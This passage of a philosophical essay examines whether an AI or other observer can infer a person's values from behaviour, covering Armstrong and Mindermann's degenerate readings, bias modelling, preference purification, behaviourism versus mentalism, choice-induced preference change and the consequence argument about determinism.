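Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. By this measure, the degenerate readings are surprisingly simple, even though they look contrived. Preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy for contrived ones, may therefore not rule them out.

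Suppose we have the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function that fit her behaviour. A few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy, and a few more turn the policy into a degenerate reading. The indifferent reading sets every reward to zero and uses a planner that follows the policy. The greedy reading gives 1 point to whatever act the policy picks and 0 to any other, and uses a planner that collects the most points. Each degenerate reading is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation of her behaviour.

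Her friend's explanation can also be rewritten at nearly the same length by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. For example, one programmer might describe the woman using rewards and a planner that maximizes them, while another uses penalties and a planner that minimizes them. Both programs predict the same behaviour because the two sign changes cancel. But a machine that takes over the numbers without the planner must be told whether to raise or lower them.

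The result depends on the language in which the programs are written. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but that can be very large. Somebody could invent a language in which the friend's explanation is the single symbol 0 and all others take up many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. An observer who picks a language because it makes human-like explanations short has put his assumptions about people into the language.

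Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent reading, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Looking only for the simplest reward function favours one that is zero everywhere, and looking only for the simplest planner favours something like the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be.

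However, the argument shows only that the degenerate readings are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, not that they are simpler than the right one. If the friend's explanation were the shortest, the degenerate readings would be slightly longer. A rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would favour the friend's explanation by about a million to one over anything 20 bits longer.

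Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right explanation is not the shortest. They point out that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. These details don't prove the conjecture, because any program that reproduces the behaviour has to include them.

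Their better argument is that behaviour doesn't come with labels showing which parts are mistakes. A record may show that somebody pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, and also pays more for chocolate that tastes better, but it doesn't show that only the first is a mistake. An explanation that separates the two probably needs extra information, and people disagree about what it should be. Even if the friend's explanation turned out to be shorter than the three in the table, its mirror image would remain a close rival.

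### If she had valued something else

Under the indifferent reading, a person would do the same things whatever she valued. Her orders from a full menu are then no more evidence of her tastes than an order in the café that sold only tea. Her order reveals her values only if she noticed other drinks and could have had them, and her values affected which one she took.

To rule out the indifferent reading, the observer needs a counterfactual such as "If she had cared less about feeling calm, she would have ordered coffee this morning." This changes her values but keeps the menu and her surroundings the same. The observer can't get this information from her policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation, but only with the values she actually has. A planner maps each reward function she might have had to a policy, and the observer sees its output for only one of them.

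Waiting for her tastes to change doesn't supply the missing information. Suppose that after a year she starts ordering coffee in the morning too. She could have come to care less about feeling calm, which is the natural explanation, but an indifferent planner could also produce the switch, because a policy can depend on the date or on everything that has happened to her so far. The observer would need evidence other than her orders to know that her values had changed.

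The observer in the first section assumed a counterfactual of this kind and described a planner when he guessed that people who prefer coffee order tea two times in ten.

### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. To reconcile this with the result, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include ideas about what counts as roughly rational and which values are likely. If people share such assumptions, a programmer could try to build them into a machine.

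Writing them down is harder than it sounds. In a discussion of Armstrong's earlier, informal version of the argument, one reader described picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich with it rather than stabbing himself. He proposed using such examples to reject any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher or is indifferent. If making the sandwich wasn't a mistake, this rules out the indifferent and reversed readings, but not the greedy reading, which scores the sandwich highest because he made it. Armstrong replied that each example removes some candidates but leaves many other wrong ones, and that anyone who adds enough examples to remove them all has in effect written out the right answer by hand.

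Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. The readers of the Castro essays shared a tendency to read too much into what students wrote under instruction. Assumptions vary between cultures, too. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour.

In ordinary cases, we have reason to trust our intuitions about why other people act, because people have similar brains. Someone who imagines what would make her order coffee at night has a fair idea of why another person does it. These intuitions are probably less reliable for people in circumstances that nobody has experienced, and even less reliable for minds unlike ours.

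### Modelling known biases

Psychologists have described many biases in detail, and a programmer can build these into a program that infers preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and k is larger for more impatient people. If k is 1 and a step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because they count for $3.44 and $3.23, but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

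In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch was closer to where she started. Suppose she is impatient, doesn't foresee the temptation and values a doughnut at 6. With k set to 1, she divides a reward's value by one plus the minutes until she gets it. The nearer branch is 2 minutes from her starting point, the branch she enters is 3 and the café is 5. When she sets out, a doughnut from the nearer branch counts for 6/3 = 2 and the café for a sixth of its value. She heads for the café, so it must be worth more than 12. At the shop door, a doughnut counts for the full 6 and the café for a third of its value. She goes in, so the café must be worth less than 18. An observer who assumes that Alice is rational may conclude that she likes this branch's doughnuts best, but one who allows for temptation concludes that she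 values the café two to three times as much as a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues also tested a case where someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and on the café trip took a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A program that allows only for random error infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Their own program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) agreed that the person prefers the café, so the judges were close to evenly split.

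The program was meant to match human judgement, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. It also works only because they left the degenerate readings out of its hypotheses. Every hypothesis describes someone who tries to get what they want and falls short in a few specified ways. This restriction is a normative assumption, and within it behaviour can distinguish temptation from a fondness for doughnuts.

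A model of how a person decides can fit their behaviour well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard softmax model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even if the person decides in a completely different way. The model still yields a definite reward function, but that function may not match what the person values.

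Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much assuming the wrong bias worsens estimates of what people value. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated dislike of losses. A program that treated these people as rational apart from random noise sometimes produced worse estimates than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she did not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one further away. The program treated her choice as if she had weighed both, and so overestimated how much she valued the small one. Modelling the right kind of bias was often enough to improve the estimate greatly, even when the program had the strength of the bias wrong.

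They also found that a program can learn more about the values of people with certain biases than about those of rational people, if it models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about how much they cared. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, so watching them removed about half of the program's uncertainty. Similarly, an observer who had seen Alice walk straight to the café would have learned less about how much she values it.

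Chan and colleagues had to simulate people because a test on real people would require knowing their true reward functions. Inferring those functions would require the same assumptions about bias that the researchers wanted to test.

A weaker assumption about how people decide may be safer, but it reveals less about what they value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a shrinking average shortfall doesn't determine how much a learner values each option, using the example of a learner who always makes the same choice. A woman who orders tea every day has no shortfall if tea is the only drink she likes, and none if she values all drinks equally, even at zero. Her choices do rule out the possibility that she prefers another available drink to tea, because then her average shortfall would never shrink.

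Abdel Sadek and colleagues can infer more about her values if they assume her choices settle into the softmax pattern as she learns what each drink is worth to her. They can then estimate the difference in value more and more accurately from how often she chooses tea and coffee. But she would have to know the true value of every drink to follow that pattern exactly, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

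### Looking beyond behaviour

An observer who could see inside someone's head might need fewer assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably winning. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both of these opposite reward functions. If the observer could see that she called because she had calculated good odds from the cards, money would be the obvious explanation.

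To find this out from a brain scan, an observer would need to know which activity stands for the cards and which for winning. Even a complete description of the mechanism may not settle the question. Armstrong imagines a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Someone who has read its whole program may still not know whether the switch coerces the machine, frees it from a constraint or changes what it likes. Similarly, somebody who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wants.

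Asking people what they want has a similar limitation. If the woman in the café says she wishes she drank less coffee, that statement is also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can produce it as easily as her coffee order. It is evidence of her values only if she is sincere and knows what she values. This is usually a fair assumption, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values.

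Evolutionary history might show which biases to expect, since some could be good shortcuts for a brain with little time to think in our ancestors' environment. An observer could infer goals from that history only by assuming that people want roughly what evolution favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this assumption, and the popularity of contraception suggests they are right.

All this evidence is still useful, but only to an observer who starts from the reasonable assumption that people mostly mean what they say and mostly try to get what they want. If the woman says she regrets her evening coffees, looks miserable the next day and pays for an app that reminds her to order tea, that observer will find her friend's explanation much more convincing.

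Values also depend on one another, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this to infer values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as health. In his account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccination is then worth (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she would value other kinds of protection against it.

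This counts against the greedy reading, which assigns value to the injection itself and doesn't connect it with flu. It doesn't count against the reversed reading, in which Miriam always acts against her values. If flu were worth +10 to her, the same formula would make the vaccination worth −1.5, and she would still get it. The structure of values helps an observer extend what he has already inferred, but de Font-Reaulx treats whether those inferences were correct as a separate problem. He also leaves open what a machine should do about a value that rests on a false belief, such as the value a smoker places on smoking because he thinks it is harmless.

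### Whether there is a true preference to find

Economists often answer that question by asking what the smoker would choose if he knew the facts. They try to find someone's true preferences by correcting for mistakes, an approach called *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the shell's faults but simply assume that the agent inside is rational. If there is no such agent, removing the mistakes may not leave a consistent set of preferences.

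One example is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who had been given the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Everyone could leave with either the mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. Psychologists can explain it by saying that losses weigh more heavily than gains, but this doesn't show what the mug was really worth to the students. The sellers may have exaggerated the loss, or the choosers may have undervalued the mug.

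Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find his true preference, they give him a double called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. But if Joe's values don't determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health, SuperReasoner has no answer to calculate. He still feels drawn to whichever food is displayed more prominently, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. He could adopt a fixed ranking, but he would have invented it, so it wouldn't show what Joe wanted all along.

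Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour can't single out a person's true reward function. Infante and colleagues' objection goes further, suggesting that for some choices there may not be one. Some reward function will always fit Joe's behaviour, so finding one that fits doesn't show that it describes what he values.

The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that choosing the more expensive of two tariffs for the same energy is a mistake, because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. Cake and fruit can't be ranked objectively in this way.

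The philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended preference purification. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that his defence still relied on an inner rational agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), Beck tries to advance the debate by separating procedural rationality, which is about how a person reaches a decision, from structural rationality, which is about whether the person's attitudes fit together. This distinction seems useful here because an observer can check whether Joe noticed the fruit and knew what was in the cake without assuming that a better-informed Joe would rank everything consistently.

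Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method of accepting only the rankings that hold however the options are presented and leaving the rest ambiguous. Under this method, the median prices for the mug show that a typical student would rather have the mug than $3 and would rather have $8 than the mug, but they don't establish whether the student would prefer the mug or $5.

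## Whether values cause choices or only summarise them

A typical student in the mug experiment preferred the mug to $3. This could mean that something in the student's mind ranked the mug above $3 and led to the choice. It could also mean only that the student takes the mug whenever those are the two options.

A baseball player's batting average sums up how often he has got a hit and is a fair guide to how often he will next month, but it doesn't cause his hits. His skill, including his timing and eyesight, is *upstream* of his hits, meaning that it is among their causes, while his average is downstream of them. If the woman's preference for tea is like the average, it describes her orders without producing any of them. A value in the sense used here must help to produce decisions, as skill helps to produce hits. Defining the word this way doesn't guarantee that people have any values.

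### Preferences as patterns in choice

In 1938, Samuelson went further than Pareto and tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices, without mentioning utility or preferences. Beck distinguishes three things that people now call revealed preference theory. The first is Samuelson's research programme, which eventually produced tools for constructing utility functions. The second is a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third, and most disputed, is a claim about what preferences are, namely that "she prefers tea to coffee" just means that she would choose tea in certain circumstances where coffee was available. Philosophers call this claim behaviourism. In economics it applies only to "preference" as a technical term, so a behaviourist can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it better.

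Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List explain in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) that Gul and Pesendorfer consider two economic theories equivalent if they have the same implications for choice. By that standard, the friend's account of the woman's evening coffees is equivalent to the account on which she dislikes everything she orders, although a machine would bring her different drinks in the morning depending on which account it acted on.

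Thoma makes a better case for behaviourism, which is that choices have many different causes. People choose from habit, impulse or a sense of obligation, and sometimes after long thought. Economists have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably different from ours. An economist who claims only that choices follow a pattern can use the same mathematics in all these cases, without relying on a theory of the mind that may be wrong.

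Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be states of mind. To represent someone's choices as consistent, a model may have to include a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Hardly anyone forms an attitude to all those conditions before having coffee, because they just want coffee. Thoma accepts that ordinary desires, such as wanting coffee, explain what people do, and thinks that patterns in choice can help us find them. So on her view, the preferences in a model can be summaries of choices even if values cause those choices.

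### Preferences as causes

The main objection to behaviourism is the argument from causality. Economists often use preferences to explain choices. But if the woman's preference for tea is just the fact that she chooses tea, the explanation amounts to saying that she chose tea because she chooses tea, and nothing can cause itself. (The argument from belief, illustrated by Sam's spoonful of wasabi, is a separate objection.)

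Mentalists avoid the problem by treating preferences as states of mind that cause choices. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of the options as she sees them, taking into account everything she considers relevant. This ranking, her beliefs and whatever limits her options together determine what she does.

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, even though nobody can see one. The best theories of economic decisions require something that functions as a preference, so economists should accept, at least provisionally, that people have preferences. Dietrich and List also separate what a theory is about from the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were an economist's only evidence, preferences could still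 be something other than choices.

The point about archaeology seems right, but the argument from the best theories is incomplete. The indifferent reading of the woman's orders also contains a reward function, but that function plays no part in producing the orders. To show that a preference is real in the relevant sense, an economist has to show that it affects what the person does. Dietrich and List would allow evidence beyond choices for this, such as what people say and what happens in their bodies.

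### How behaviourists reply

One reply is that explanations needn't cite causes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that behaviourists should reject the view of explanation the objection relies on, and hold instead that a theory explains by unifying, which means bringing many facts under a few patterns. This answers the charge of circularity, since one order can be an instance of a much wider pattern. But it doesn't help an observer who needs to know what would happen if the woman came to care less about her sleep.

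Another reply is that explanations should cite causes, but choices can cause other choices. This relies on the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible change to X, made without disturbing anything else that affects Y, would change Y. If someone turns on the gas and then lights it, the first choice caused the second, because he wouldn't have struck the match with the gas off. A behaviourist could therefore say that choosing coffee over tea causes a person to choose a coin toss for coffee over one for tea.

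Beck asks what changing only the first choice would involve. The chooser's hand would have to end up on the tea while everything in her head stayed the same. Whatever made her want coffee would still lead her to choose the coin toss for coffee. The two choices normally go together because they have a common cause.

A behaviourist might say that talk of preferences is really about how circumstances cause choices. Beck accepts that circumstances cause choices, but objects that they would have to include the person's beliefs, which behaviourists wanted to leave out. The behaviourist view also makes poor use of evidence. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair, Vince because he hates Christmas fairs and Tony because he thinks nobody else will give. Tony is sorry that the fair won't happen, which suggests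 that he would contribute if others did, and an observer can work this out before seeing him do it. This inference makes sense if one state of mind produces both his regret and his choices. A behaviourist can record that regret and later giving tend to go together, but has no obvious reason to expect them to.

A claim about what causes someone's choices can also be false when a summary of those choices is true. Suppose an observer watches Thoma only on days when she has no important meeting, and correctly notes that she picked coffee over tea every time. If he concludes that whatever produces her choices always favours coffee, he is wrong, because she would pick tea on a day with an important meeting. Behaviourists can avoid this mistake by including all the choices she *would* make in their summary, but then they are describing something about her that holds even when she isn't choosing.

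### Preferences as dispositions

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, thinks that a preference is a disposition to choose that depends on what the chooser believes, and that its causes can vary from case to case. A disposition is what something would do in given circumstances because of its causal properties. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it stays dry.

In one example, Tony gets food poisoning after eating pepperoni pizza and refuses it on three later occasions. The first time, his stomach turns. The second time, he feels fine but remembers being ill and decides against it. The third time, he refuses it out of habit. Tony has the same preference throughout, but each refusal has a different cause.

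The cause of a pattern of choices doesn't have to be in a mind. Suppose someone compares cars two at a time and picks whichever wins on at least two of comfort, speed and price. If car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, her preferences go round in a circle. A three-member hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs can do the same, even if each member has a consistent ranking. The buyer's circle comes from a shortcut that saves mental effort, while the committee's comes from its voting rules. Showing the cars differently might help the buyer, but a university that wants consistent decisions from the committee has to change the rules.

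Guala's account explains how economists can predict choices without knowing any psychology. For example, they can know that Tony would go elsewhere if his usual restaurant raised the price of his favourite pizza by five dollars. But a disposition doesn't explain how a choice comes about. Molière mocked doctors for the same kind of empty explanation when they said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The mechanism matters when circumstances change in a new way. If the restaurant could prove that its pepperoni was safe, the Tony who refused after thinking about it might order some, while the Tony who refused from habit might not even read the notice.

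An observer who wants to know what Tony values has to look at the causes of his disposition, which Guala leaves to psychology. Guala objects to Dietrich and List partly because their account makes it too easy to count as a mentalist. If anything that motivates an act is a mental state, economists have been mentalists all along, and it is unclear what their debate has been about.

### Worley's model

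Worley treats values as the inputs to whatever process generates a person's decisions, and preferences as statistical regularities that can be observed in the person's actions afterwards. This reverses the usual order, in which preferences come first and decisions follow from them. Worley allows one exception, since people can notice their own preferences and be influenced by them. A woman who realises that she always orders tea may start to think of herself as a tea drinker, and order it partly for that reason.

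Seeing more of her orders would give the observer a better estimate of the regularity, but might never reveal a value that she hasn't had occasion to act on. Worley hopes to discover such values in advance by studying what generates them. Worley's "best guess" is that the model's inputs are *valence*, the felt goodness or badness of things. Worley also guesses that valence comes from the brain's attempts to reduce errors in its own predictions, but reports no experiment that tests either idea. If both are right, finding out what people value is partly a problem for neuroscience.

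Defining values as "inputs to the decision process" is too broad, because the menu, the price and the woman's belief that the tea is drinkable are also inputs. Charlie Steiner, whose objection led Worley to the puzzle about choice, also thought it a mistake to call these inputs values. He found it plausible that the brain rates most decisions on a single scale, but he didn't accept that people mean this scale when they talk about their values. Two people might feel equally good, one about being honest and the other about winning, and they would get the same score on a measure of valence. Worley agreed that the neuroscience wouldn't be enough by itself.

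### Changing the value and watching the choice

The interventionist account that Beck uses against the behaviourists also provides a test for values. A value causes a choice if changing the value would change the choice while the options and the person's beliefs about them stayed the same. The indifferent planner fails this test. Observation alone can't reveal the failure, but an experimenter can sometimes intervene to check for it.

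In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed how much rats wanted a food, in an experiment that resembles Tony's food poisoning. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and got another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn anything new about the food by pressing it. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. All the rats had the same lever, but they differed in how much they wanted the food it used to deliver.

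Adams found in 1982 that the result depends on practice. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the illness, but rats that had earned it with 500 kept pressing. A value can apparently help to start a behaviour and then stop affecting it once the behaviour becomes a habit. It is less clear that practice alone does this to people. In five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to produce such habits through extra training and failed each time.

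A rat's appetite for pellets is also far from what people usually call a value. Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland studied something closer in *Motivated decision making* (2002). They asked people to choose between television sets that differed in several ways, including environmental impact. Some participants first did a task that brought environmental values to mind. The task led to greener choices, but only among people who already saw those values as central to who they were.

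This result is the right kind of evidence, because people chose differently among the same television sets. But the task made a value more prominent without changing what anyone valued. The result therefore shows at most that a value affects a choice when the person is thinking about that value, which fits the idea that people act on only some of their values at any moment. Psychologists have also failed to reproduce several well-known effects of such reminders, so the finding would need large replications before anyone relied on it.

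In a 2014 study, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv tried to change a value directly by giving participants exercises meant to convince them that caring for others matters. Afterwards, participants rated such values as more important and were more willing to volunteer. But exercises like these can also change what people believe about volunteering, or let them guess what the experimenters hope to see. It is much easier to change how much a rat values a food pellet without changing anything else.

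### When choosing changes what people like

Choices can also influence values. In 1956, Jack Brehm had 225 women rate household appliances, choose one of two to take home, and then rate the appliances again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. The usual explanation is that giving up something nearly as good is uncomfortable, and that people feel better once they see a bigger difference between the two options. Psychologists repeated the experiment in many forms over the next fifty years.

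Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the design can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides extra information about what the person liked all along. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a kettle, but her first ratings are each off by a point, so she gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster. When she rates them again, her errors will be different, and on average she will give the toaster a 6 and the kettle a 4. The gap between her ratings has widened by two points, but she likes both as much as before. Chen and Risen also had people rate everything twice *before* choosing. The gap between the option they later chose and the one they later rejected still grew from the first rating to the second, before any choice could have caused it.

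Researchers then looked for designs without this flaw. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too briefly to read, and then told them which one they had picked. Such a choice can't reveal an existing preference, but people still rated the destination higher afterwards, though not when a computer had made the choice. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Maya Enisman and colleagues combined results from studies that had corrected for Chen and Risen's problem and found that a real effect remained.

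People can come to like something they never chose. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they usually explained the choice easily, sometimes citing a feature that only the face they had been handed had. In a later study, the same group found that people who chose again between the same two faces were more likely to pick the one they had been tricked into thinking they chose.

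This is close to the intervention Beck imagined, in which someone changes the result of a choice and leaves the chooser's mind alone. Here, later choices did change. The effect seems to depend on what people believe about their own choices, so it still doesn't help the behaviourist, though it does support Worley's exception for people who notice their own preferences.

It also means that an observer can't always treat values as fixed. If the woman picks tea almost at random on her first visit and grows fonder of it because she picked it, her later orders will be consistent and satisfy the weak axiom. The observer will correctly report that she now prefers tea, but he will be wrong if he thinks this preference explains her first order. A robot that learns by repeatedly asking someone to compare two options could create some of the preferences it later records.

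It is uncertain how far this goes, because the experiments mostly ask people to choose between options they find about equally appealing and care little about, such as appliances or photographs of strangers. They don't show that anyone could be tricked into caring less about their children. When the options are about equally appealing, as with Joe's cake and fruit, the person may have had no settled preference before choosing.

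### What a ranking leaves out

Even a stable and accurate ranking would leave out much of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as judging it. If a woman turns down a job that would require her to mislead customers, a ranking of jobs records only that she put it below her present job. Someone who knows she refused for the sake of honesty can also predict that she would turn down a better-paid job of the same kind, and that she might accept this one if the company changed its sales methods.

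Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by each of her values separately, then weighs those judgements against one another as far as she can, and then acts on the result. Preferences form only at the weighing stage, and sometimes they don't form at all. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A single reward function can't represent this, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. In this model, people don't have to go through every stage each time, since they can store the results as habits.

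Many inference methods treat values as features with weights, as a route planner weighs hills against traffic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is too simple for a value like helpfulness. To judge whether an act was helpful, a person has to work out what someone else was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to recover such concepts, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information because they have learned from how people use the words.

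In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) looks for values in what happens before a person has any options to rank. Someone who makes a witty remark to colleagues chose it over saying nothing, but he had already decided to look out for chances to be witty, and Edelman thinks this earlier decision reveals more about him. On this view, values partly determine which options a person considers, so an observer who starts from those options misses some of the values' influence.

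Edelman calls such a habit of attention a value only if the person sees it as more than a means to an end. A driver watches the road in order not to crash, and would happily let a clone do it for her, so her habit doesn't count. Someone who has decided to be open with her friends wouldn't send a clone to be open for her, because she sees openness as part of a good friendship.

Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children. A ranking puts the job above her other options, but Edelman wants to know how she found it. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, she will have considered a wide variety of options, and her choice expresses that value. If she was desperately looking for anything that paid, he thinks the choice reflects her situation more than her values. That seems too strict, because even a desperate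 search shows that she cares whether her children eat. But he is right that the job's place in a ranking doesn't show whether she wanted it or had nothing better.

Edelman proposes interviewing people to tell such cases apart, though he admits their answers would be harder to verify than purchase records. The participants in the photograph experiment gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. But Edelman's interviews would also ask for recent occasions when the person looked for a chance to act on the value, including chances she didn't take. Such occasions are probably harder to invent on the spot than reasons.

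## Whether determinism leaves anything to choose

Edelman's interviewer would ask people about chances they could have taken but didn't. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before those people were born had already settled which chances they would take, so it isn't clear that they could have taken any others. Put as an argument, Worley's puzzle has three premises:

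1. An act shows what a person values only if the person chose it.
2. A person chose an act only if the person could have done something else.
3. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done anything other than what they did.

Together these imply that, if determinism is true, no act shows what anybody values.

If we reply that determinism may be false, an observer who sees a woman order tea has to wait for physicists to settle the question before deciding what she likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a similar objection about praise. It would be absurd, the objection goes, if Kevin had to wait for physicists to settle the question before he could be grateful to Denise for picking up his mail.

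Unchosen behaviour can also show what someone values, so the premise that only chosen acts do isn't quite true. A man who blushes whenever a certain colleague walks in probably cares what she thinks of him, though he doesn't choose to blush. His blush is evidence because he would be less likely to blush if he didn't care. But economists and AI researchers mostly treat acts as choices, so the argument still threatens their methods if the other two premises hold.

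### Why determinism seems to leave no alternatives

Philosophers usually defend the premise that nobody could have done otherwise with the *consequence argument*. An influential version comes from van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. A judge can stop an execution by raising his hand at a certain moment. He is calm, healthy and under no pressure. He thinks it over and keeps his hand down, and the prisoner dies. Van Inwagen argues that, if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand:

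1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth and the laws of physics together entail the state of the world at that moment.
2. If he had raised his hand, the world would have been in a different state at that moment.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made the true description of that state false.
4. Anyone who can make a statement false can also make false whatever entails it. So he could have made the combination of the past and the laws false.
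5. He had no power over the world before his birth, so he must have been able to make the laws false.
6. Nobody can make a law of physics false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen argues that anyone who could falsify a statement that combines the past with the laws of nature could falsify the laws alone. His example makes this step easier to see. The statement is "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska." He can make it false only by going to Alaska, because he can't change what happened to the Armada.

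He defends the claim that nobody can make a law false by imagining a physicist who could build a machine that pushes protons to twice the speed of light. The machine is too expensive, so nobody builds it and nothing ever travels faster than light. "Nothing travels faster than light" is then true, but it isn't a law, because somebody could have shown it to be false.

Van Inwagen uses "laws of physics" to mean laws of nature that are not about how rational agents voluntarily behave. He leaves open whether people could do otherwise in a world where laws about voluntary behaviour determined what they did.

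In 1983 he gave another version, which relies on the rule that if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether it leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. For example, a poker player who can't change the fact that his opponent holds a straight flush, or that a straight flush beats his two pairs, can't change the fact that he has lost. The rule sounds obvious, but Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, so nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, and the same is true of tails. The rule then implies that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, but anyone could have tossed it.

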